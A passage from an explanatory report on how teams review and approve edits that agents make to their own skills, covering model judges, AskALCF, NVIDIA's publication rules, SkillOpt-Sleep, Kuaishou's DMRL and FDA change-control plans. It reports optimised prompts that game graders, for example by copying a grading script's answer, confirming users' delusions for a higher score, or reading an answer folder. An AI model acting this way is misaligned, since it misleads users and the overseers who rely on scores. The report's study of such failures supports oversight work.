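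A strict statistical test can reduce this load. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with forest data, REUSE accepted three quarters fewer changes than picking the best score did, so a person approving each accepted change would have had fewer to read. Reviewing only the final skill against the version in use would reduce the reading further, as long as the live agent keeps the old version until that review.

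### Whether optimised prompts reveal their exploits

Reading an edit helps only if the text gives away what is wrong with it. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested this with GEPA on three tasks whose scoring they had deliberately made exploitable:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the score rewarded following the hint.
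- Simulated users asked about dubious beliefs, and the score rewarded agreeing with those who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past.
- The model had to build chains of words and criticise its own work, and a grader was more likely to reject links whose flaws the model admitted.

Most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit openly. One told the model to infer from a user's history whether they were a sceptic or a believer, then debunk a sceptic's suspicions and confirm a believer's. Models that had learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. A reviewer therefore seems to have a better chance of spotting an exploit in an edited prompt than in a trained model.

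*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gave agents a channel for requesting information, but the prompts that GEPA wrote for some models taught them to predict what they needed from visible features of the task. The researchers could see this by reading the prompts.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a model delete the passages that described exploits. Exploitation and the flawed score both fell, while performance on the real goal rose. This suggests that a team can check a suspicious line by removing it and running the agent again. If the validation score falls but an independent measure of quality improves, the line was probably helping the agent exploit the grader.

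However, deleting the obvious passages did not always stop the exploitation. One leftover line, which described the model as a logic engine that works with a grading script, made the model copy the script's answer more often. Another recommended words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. Both lines look like harmless notes on role and tone. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot such lines, but their experiments used a model to do the editing.

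Their method can also miss a flaw that the model already exploits without any instruction, because the optimiser doesn't need to mention it. This happened in an early version of the word-chain task, where the model often skipped the self-criticism from the start.

The researchers also knew which exploits to look for because they had planted them, an advantage that a reviewer of an ordinary skill lacks. SkillOpt's rule to write computed values instead of formulas is readable, but it looks like a technical preference unless the reviewer knows that the grader cannot calculate formulas. Wahi points out that the text of a prompt is open to inspection but its effect on behaviour may not be, because the same instruction can work differently with different inputs. Reviewers therefore need to see what the agent does with the text as well as read it.

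### Model judges in place of people

If people are slow and inconsistent, a language model could review changes instead. In the studies with measured results, models did much better at some kinds of judgement than at others.

| What the model had to judge | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of two skills works better, from the text alone (Huang and colleagues) | 46.4% correct |
| The same with a checklist, on pairs with clearer differences | 73.8% correct |
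| Whether a run caused harm (*Practice Makes Unsafe*) | 93% agreement with people |
| Whether a grading guide supports the human verdict on a run (Zhu and colleagues) | 82% at first, 96% after revision |
| Finding and repairing known security flaws (*Can AI find and repair insecure code?*) | About 50% in 2024, 75–80% in 2025 |

Models did best when they had a record of what the agent had done, or precise criteria for judging it, and worst when they had to predict from a skill's text whether it would work. Asking a model whether the agent sent a file outside the company is therefore more reasonable than asking it whether a new instruction is a good idea.

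Zhu and colleagues had a system revise its own grading guides, called rubrics, and accepted a revision only if it passed a check on runs not used to write it. They then got the 96% figure by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro whether each rubric would lead to the same verdict as a human reference on 50 test cases. They describe this as a model-assisted audit, not a new study of human judges. It shows that the rubrics improved, but not that a model using them would agree with people 96% of the time.

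High agreement can also be meaningless. If 95 of 100 edits are harmless, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time but misses all five harmful ones. Kirgis and colleagues had the reverse problem with a separate AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft from their agents in about 15 rounds of revision. Both papers were poor, but with no good papers to compare, the researchers could not tell whether the reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected anything.

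That reviewer did find many of the faults the human experts later named. It pointed out, for instance, that testing six hand-designed statistics could not prove that no statistic would work. But it listed the worst faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important, mostly adding caveats instead of changing the research. One external AI tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. An agent that edits its own skills should therefore not be able to choose which judge to listen to.

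Human judges disagree with each other, which limits how closely a model can be expected to match them. If two conference committees agree on only three quarters of papers, a model that matches one committee 75% of the time may be doing as well as a second committee. But the model is easier to exploit than a committee, because an optimiser can test thousands of phrasings against it and find one it rates highly. Wahi describes a case in which a prompt's pass rate rose because it copied the judge's vocabulary.

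FrontierCode combines people and models in a more promising way. Maintainers write the criteria once, ordinary tests check whatever they can, and a model grades matters such as readability. To test the grading, each task's author first tries to get a bad solution accepted, as a lazy programmer might. The author then writes an unusual but valid solution to check that it passes, and four solutions of differing quality to see whether the scores separate them. According to Lu and colleagues, the benchmark accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. But each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours, or at least 6,000 hours for 150 tasks.

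Few teams have the resources to do that for a skill, but they can copy the method of testing the judge. A team could occasionally add a known bad edit to the review queue, in a copy of the system where it can do no harm, and count how often the reviewer catches it. The test works for both human and model reviewers. It measures the share of bad changes that get through, which is the most important thing to know, and may also help keep human reviewers alert.

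### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only a higher score and a new skill file is unlikely to find a problem. The table shows a more useful summary for SkillOpt's rule about formulas.

| Information | For the rule to write computed values |
|---|---|
| Text difference | A new rule to write values, even if the request mentions formulas |
| Wins and regressions | More spreadsheets pass the grader, but tests that change the data afterwards fail |
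| Sample transcripts | A user asks for a working formula and gets a fixed number |
| New access | None |
| Interests affected | The score benefits, and users who later update their data lose |

The reviewer should see a diff between the candidate and the version in use, with deletions as easy to see as additions. Wahi mentions a case in which corrupted labels led an optimiser to remove correct compliance rules, which someone reading only the new text might never notice. For a new skill, the reviewer should also see the descriptions of the most similar existing skills, because a new skill can make an old one harder for the model to select. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's selection score was 0.84 with 50 unrelated skills in the library but only 0.59 with 50 very similar ones.

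The summary should group wins and regressions by type of work and list the most serious regressions first. Otherwise a reviewer may give a fatal flaw the same attention as a trivial one, as the agents did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The summary should also include the result of the paired test, so that reviewers don't spend time explaining a difference that is probably due to chance.

The harness should pick the sample transcripts, because an optimiser trying to get its edit accepted might pick flattering ones. The sample should include every severe regression and a few random wins. A reviewer who reads the wins may discover that the agent found the answer in a folder it shouldn't have opened. Runs that passed with a low process score are also good candidates. The reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing any model judge's assessment, to reduce automation bias.

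New access should have its own entry, even if it adds only one line to the skill. Wahi argues that giving an agent access to files is more than a short text edit if the main effect is to expose an answer key. The same applies to adding an email recipient or permission to issue refunds. The reviewer should see both the access requested in the text and the access the agent used in the test runs, since an edit can lead an agent to use access it already had but never needed.

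The summary should list who gains from the change and who might lose, since that determines who should review it. A programmer can judge whether a script is readable, but if a new rule makes customers happier by granting more refunds, whoever is responsible for the refund budget should approve it. If the rule makes refunds harder to get, someone who deals with customers should also read the transcripts.

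## How deployed systems approve changes

Teams that deploy agents have to decide which checks are practical and who makes the final decision. At a supercomputing centre in the United States, people must approve every change to a support assistant. A Chinese video company tests edits to an advertising agent's skill on live traffic, apparently without anyone approving each one.

Reports from deployed systems can show that a process is workable and what resources it requires. They can seldom show that it prevents harm, because most don't compare it with a weaker process applied to the same agent and the same proposed changes. Benchmarks do little to fill this gap. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to May 2026 and found no benchmark that followed a skill through several rounds of revision. Most benchmarks also recorded only passes and failures,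 not cost or delay. EvoPathBench has since followed skills through five rounds, but in a simulated market.

### Experts and control cases at a supercomputing centre

AskALCF answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, *AskALCF*, 2026). An assistant looks up passages in the centre's documentation and writes an answer. A separate diagnostic system then reads the logs and works out why an answer failed. The cause may be information missing from the documentation, a search that missed the relevant passage, poor instructions, a model error or a broken tool. Identifying the cause matters because rewriting the assistant's instructions can't add information that the documentation lacks.

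Most of the changes the researchers tested were to this diagnostic system rather than to the assistant. The system consists of 28 ordered rules, prompts for a model that judges the result, and a policy on when the model's judgment can override the rules. The model's weights stay fixed, so changing the system is much like editing an agent's instructions.

Three scientists labelled 150 logged answers, and a fourth settled disagreements, though about two thirds of the answers had only one label. Each scientist could accept the system's diagnosis or correct it and explain why. A correction shows there is an error, and the explanation suggests which rule or instruction to change. The system recorded blank items as uncertain rather than as agreement, which is a sensible precaution with busy reviewers.

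Each proposed change then went through the same steps:

1. A person identifies a recurring error and proposes one limited change.
2. Before any test, that person lists the target cases that the change should fix and the control cases that it should leave alone.
3. The diagnostic system runs again with the change.
4. The team accepts the change only if the target cases improve and the control cases stay stable.

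The lists have to come first because someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find some group of cases that improved.

The researchers ran 16 trials. Four were reference runs to measure the starting point and the random variation. The other 12 each tested a change, and the researchers accepted three and rejected nine. The table shows how often the diagnosis matched the experts' after each accepted change.

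| Version | 98 answers used to design changes | 52 reserved answers | All 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| The judge may overrule seven kinds of rule | 80 | 37 | 117 |
| Revised checks on documentation and follow-up questions | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Stricter rules on follow-up questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

To measure run-to-run variation, the researchers edited a prompt without changing its meaning. After the edit, 9 of 171 diagnoses changed in one run and 11 in another. Only two diagnoses changed both times, so the team could not eliminate the variation by removing a few unstable cases.

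Variation of this size makes small gains hard to trust. If ten diagnoses each switch between right and wrong at random, the total typically moves by about three (√10 ≈ 3.2), and the last two accepted changes gained three each. The case for those changes therefore depends on the target cases listed in advance, not on the totals. The evidence for letting the judge overrule some rules is stronger. That trial reused the judge's saved outputs, so there was no random variation, and it corrected nine diagnoses with no regressions.

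The gain on the reserved answers, from 67% to 77%, is only five answers. If no answers got worse, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.03, and even one regression would raise it above 0.05. The reserved answers also had some influence on which changes were kept. The paper states that the team did not use them to select changes, but it describes the team reversing one revision when agreement on the evaluation set fell from 72% to 66%.

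The share of the 2,174 logged answers that the system could not diagnose fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. That makes the logs more useful, but experts checked only 150 of the diagnoses.

### Repairs to the assistant itself

Jiang and colleagues also tested two repairs to the assistant offline. One was a new prompt to stop it from asking unnecessary follow-up questions. They ran the old prompt twice and the new one once on 288 questions from real users.

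| | Old prompt | Old prompt, repeated | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: asked a follow-up question | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8: should have asked but did not | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6: asked a follow-up question | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6: should have asked but did not | 15 | 17 | 24 |

With Opus 4.8, the new prompt led to 44 fewer follow-up questions in a simple before-and-after comparison, but the repeat shows that 17 of those would have disappeared anyway. Such comparisons often overstate the improvement when a team picks cases because they went wrong once, since some will go right the next time without any repair. An average can also stay stable while many individual results change. In one repeat of an unchanged setup, the overall rate moved by only 1.6 percentage points although 14.4% of individual results changed.

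The new prompt also made the assistant more likely to guess when it should have asked which computer the user meant. A score that counted only follow-up questions would have missed this. The researchers leave it to experts to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The control cases also changed, so part of the benefit may have come from changing the prompt at all rather than from the new instruction.

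The content's owner approved the other repair, a documentation page about AI coding assistants. Answers included 7.0% of the relevant facts without the page, 20.2% with it, and 6.0% with an unrelated page of the same length. The researchers gave the page directly to the model, so 20.2% is an upper limit that assumes the search always finds the page.

People keep control through permissions as well as instructions. Support staff must approve each drafted reply to a support ticket before it is sent. The system can draft documentation changes, but its account does not have permission to merge them into the live collection, and the owners of the affected files must approve each merge. At the time of the paper, none of the system's knowledge changes had completed this process.

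AskALCF shows that experts can run controlled trials of changes to an agent's text. It also gives a rough idea of the effort required: four people labeled answers, 12 proposals led to three accepted changes, and a quarter of all trials were reference runs. It does not yet provide evidence that users get better answers or that human approval has stopped a harmful change.

In the centre's records, 18% of the support threads marked complete were not resolved, and 319 resolved threads were never marked complete. An agent rewarded for tickets marked complete would therefore learn partly from false successes.

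### NVIDIA's rules for publishing skills

AskALCF relies on experts who know the work. A company that publishes skills for many agents needs rules that it can apply to all of them. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* sets out three stages:

1. Automatic checks cover the skill's format, licence, personal data and unsafe characters, and a scanner looks for security problems. A severe finding blocks publication.
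2. A comparison with the existing catalogue looks for duplicates. The result is only advisory.
3. Agents attempt a fixed set of tasks in an isolated environment, once with the skill and once without it. A failing verdict blocks publication.

The person who submits the skill has to supply the tasks. The tasks should include negative cases, in which the agent should not use the skill, such as a request to summarise a contract when the skill is for invoices. Without tasks, the live stage does not run, and reviewers treat the skill's report as missing.

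The live runs produce scores for security, correctness, discoverability (whether agents find the skill when they need it), effectiveness and efficiency. To pass, a skill must meet the standard on every configured dimension with at least one supported agent. The report also shows how much each score differs from the score without the skill, but this difference does not affect whether the skill passes.

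Suppose an invoice skill raises the share of correct invoices from 60% to 95% but sometimes copies bank details into a public file. If a rule averaged the five scores, the large gain could make up for the security failure, which NVIDIA's rule does not allow. NVIDIA's rule is the clearest published example of an acceptance rule that treats some harms as limits instead of weighing them against a higher score.

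The rules are less well suited to skills that agents keep rewriting. They compare runs with the skill to runs without it, so a revision could pass even if it is much worse than the version it replaces. A third set of runs, using the old version, would solve this. Requiring only one agent to pass is also a low bar, because skills transfer unevenly between models. And because the submitter writes the tasks, a misunderstanding in the skill can reappear in its tests, a problem that sealed audits address.

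NVIDIA gives no figures on how many harmful skills these rules have stopped or how many useful ones they have held back. The rules clearly add work, since somebody has to write the tasks and every agent has to attempt each one twice.

### What SkillOpt-Sleep asks the user to approve

SkillOpt-Sleep, Microsoft's overnight version of SkillOpt, leaves approval of changes to a single user. According to the tool's listing on mcpservers.org, a run normally reads the last 72 hours of sessions, extracts up to 40 recurring tasks and makes up to four edits. It saves the edits that pass the validation test in a separate folder with a report, and leaves the live files unchanged.

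The user has to approve only the replacement of the live files with the proposed ones. The tool's instructions require the agent to show the user the old and new scores and the exact edits before recommending the replacement. The program infers the tasks and checks behind those scores from old conversations, and the user does not have to approve them. If the program mistakes an answer the user tolerated for one the user liked, the validation score will reward similar answers. The user can export the tasks, correct them and run the tool on the corrected list.

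Three settings determine how much protection the process gives.

| Setting | Default | If the user changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic adoption | Off | Edits that pass the test go live without the user |
| Validation test | On | The tool accepts every proposed edit |
| Rejection of any edit that lowers the score on a single task | Off | Each validation task becomes a regression limit |

If a user turned on automatic adoption and switched off the test, edits could go live with no check. The original SkillOpt, however, produces an error if a user tries to switch off its validation test, according to Microsoft's documentation.

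Leaving the regression limit off by default makes sense because, as with GRASP's limit, chance failures can block a harmless edit. If the agent passed all ten validation tasks before the edit but fails each one 10% of the time by chance, the tool would reject an edit with no effect 65% of the time. But with the limit off, the user has to find regressions by reading the report, and a person who gets a new proposal every morning may soon stop reading closely.

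When the user connects a real model, the tool sends excerpts from past sessions to the model's provider, and it may not remove every password or other secret first. The listing recommends checking sensitive sessions by hand. It also describes a higher score as evidence about one run, not a guarantee of broader improvement, which is fair because the test uses only part of a set of 40 tasks.

### Live advertising experiments

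An advertising platform can measure some effects of an edit directly, by trying it on users. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DMRL*, describe a system that does this at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The skill tells an agent how to tune the settings that determine which advertisements people see. A round works as follows:

1. An editing model proposes eight edits to the skill. Each specifies a place in the document, an action and the new text.
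2. For each edited skill, a second agent chooses settings for the advertising system. It can change only settings on an approved list, within fixed ranges.
3. Different groups of users get the different settings, while a control group gets the best settings found so far.
4. A predictor uses the results of the first day to estimate the value of each edit over seven days. The researchers trained it on about 12 million records from earlier experiments, covering four types of user.
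5. Each edit receives a rating, and training makes the editing model more likely to propose edits with high ratings.

The rating A of an edit is

A = α(R − m) / (1.4826 × MAD + δ) + (1 − α)(R − R₀) / (R₀ + δ) − λC.

R is the edit's estimated long-term value, m is the median value for the eight edits, and R₀ is the value for the control group. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how spread out the eight values are and is not dominated by one extreme result. C is a penalty that rises with how much text and meaning the edit changes and with the risk of changing that part of the skill. The weights α and λ balance these terms, and δ is a small constant.

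An edit therefore does well if it beats the other edits, beats the control group and changes little. A large enough gain can outweigh the penalty for larger changes, whereas no gain can override the limits in NVIDIA's rules. The agent also cannot go beyond the approved list of settings, however large the predicted gain.

The researchers compared DMRL with three other ways of improving the skill, all using the same predictor. The SAGE in this table is a reinforcement learning method, not the acceptance rule of the same name. The overall value combines time spent in the app and advertising revenue into a single economic figure, and the researchers consider gains above 0.01% meaningful.

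| Method | App use, day 1 | App use, 7 days | Ad spending, day 1 | Ad spending, 7 days | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | +0.049% | −0.094% | +0.757% | −0.911% | −0.049% |
| SkillRL | +0.101% | +0.133% | −1.547% | −0.430% | +0.004% |
| SkillOpt | +0.012% | +0.069% | −0.515% | +0.548% | +0.024% |
| DMRL | −0.020% | +0.082% | +0.644% | +0.960% | +0.052% |

SAGE improved both measures on the first day but worsened both over the week, so a team that decided after one day would have kept SAGE's changes. With SkillOpt, spending fell on the first day but rose over the week. An acceptance rule based on immediate results can therefore accept harmful changes or reject beneficial ones, even with a very large number of users.

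DMRL's lead over SkillOpt is less certain than it appears in the table, because the paper gives no error bars. The complete system was also tested in several other experiments, at different times and on different users, and its overall gain ranged from 0.021% to 0.064%, a wider spread than its 0.028-point lead. In one experiment, the complete system raised overall value by 0.021%, while a version without the penalty for larger edits reduced it by 0.018%, which gives some support to preferring small edits.

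Unlike most reports on deployed agents, this one includes control groups, which show how the edits affected the business but not whether the approval process prevented harm. To test that, Kuaishou would have to send the same edits through two approval processes and compare the results. The paper also doesn't describe a person approving individual edits, so some users may experience a bad edit before the system learns to avoid it.

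The measures of success are also business metrics, so more time in the app counts as a benefit even if people later regret it. The experiments would miss anyone who gets annoyed and leaves after a month. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system could focus too much on revenue and harm users' autonomy or content variety. They list safeguards, including separate checks on different groups of users, but do not report how often any of them stopped a change.

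### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a change first reaches a small share of users or tasks and spreads only if nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, the team needs a way to roll it back. The documentation for the deployed systems describes parts of this process, but no system's documentation covers all of it in detail.

| System | Before full release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AskALCF | Offline trials, then approval by the owners of the files | No knowledge change written by the system has reached this point |
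| SkillOpt-Sleep | A separate folder until the user adopts the change | Backup copies of the old files |
| DMRL | Limited rollout, with a control group | Monitoring for anomalies, with no published thresholds for reversing a change |

SkillOpt saves a copy of the skill after every step, so a team can return to any earlier version.

The rarer the harm, the longer a stage should last. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day, and a new skill causes serious harm in one of every 1,000 tasks that use it. As with the side-effect check, the team needs about 3,000 tasks to be fairly sure of seeing at least one case. That takes 30 days if 1% of tasks use the new skill and three days if 10% do. Either stage would cause about three harmful incidents on average, whereas a full release would cause about ten every day. A small first stage gives people time to react before the harm becomes frequent,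 though they need just as many tasks to detect it.

Restoring an earlier skill file does not undo payments or messages the agent has already sent. It may not restore the agent's behaviour either, because the agent may have written other skills or memories while the faulty skill was in use. A useful rollback record therefore shows which version of each skill was active whenever the agent acted or saved new text. DMRL's results also suggest that a team should keep the old version available beyond the first day.

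### A precedent from medical devices

Manufacturers of medical software faced a similar problem before agents began rewriting their skills. They wanted to improve devices that use AI without applying for permission every time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this if the manufacturer agrees on the changes in advance. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts:

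- a description of the planned changes,
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without a new application. For example, a company whose software looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and state the accuracy the retrained version must reach before release.

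According to Healthcare Dive, the manufacturer must explain in the methods section how it will determine that the changed device is still safe and effective, and every change must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally binding.

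The FDA has authorised such plans under all three of its main routes to market, so the process is workable. Authorisation shows only that manufacturers can write acceptable plans, not that devices with a plan harm fewer patients than devices without one. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an international forum of regulators posted its own guidance on these plans for software, aiming to make national rules more alike.

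For agents, the main benefit is that the team sets the standard before it sees a candidate, so nobody can relax a limit because one rewrite scored well. AskALCF's lists of target and control cases do the same on a smaller scale. DMRL's approved list of settings is the closest equivalent to a description of permitted changes.

The comparison with device manufacturers fails in several ways. A manufacturer knows roughly what it will change, but a team running a rewriting loop does not know what the optimiser model will propose. The team could still restrict which sections of a skill may change, or rule out new permissions, but restricting the text does not restrict its effects on the agent's behaviour.

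It is also harder to define the intended use of a general agent than that of a program that reads brain scans, a problem the FDA recognises for devices based on generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, described in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency notes that such devices can change through their prompts, search methods, control logic or underlying model. The FDA is considering an assessment similar to the way doctors qualify, and whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards.

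The ideas in the discussion paper are not yet policy or draft guidance, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that in October 2026, US and British regulators were still working on rules better suited to generative AI.

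The most important difference is who approves the plan. A medical device manufacturer has to convince an outside agency that its criteria are good enough, while a company that lets a support agent rewrite its own skills usually chooses the criteria, runs the tests and judges the results itself.
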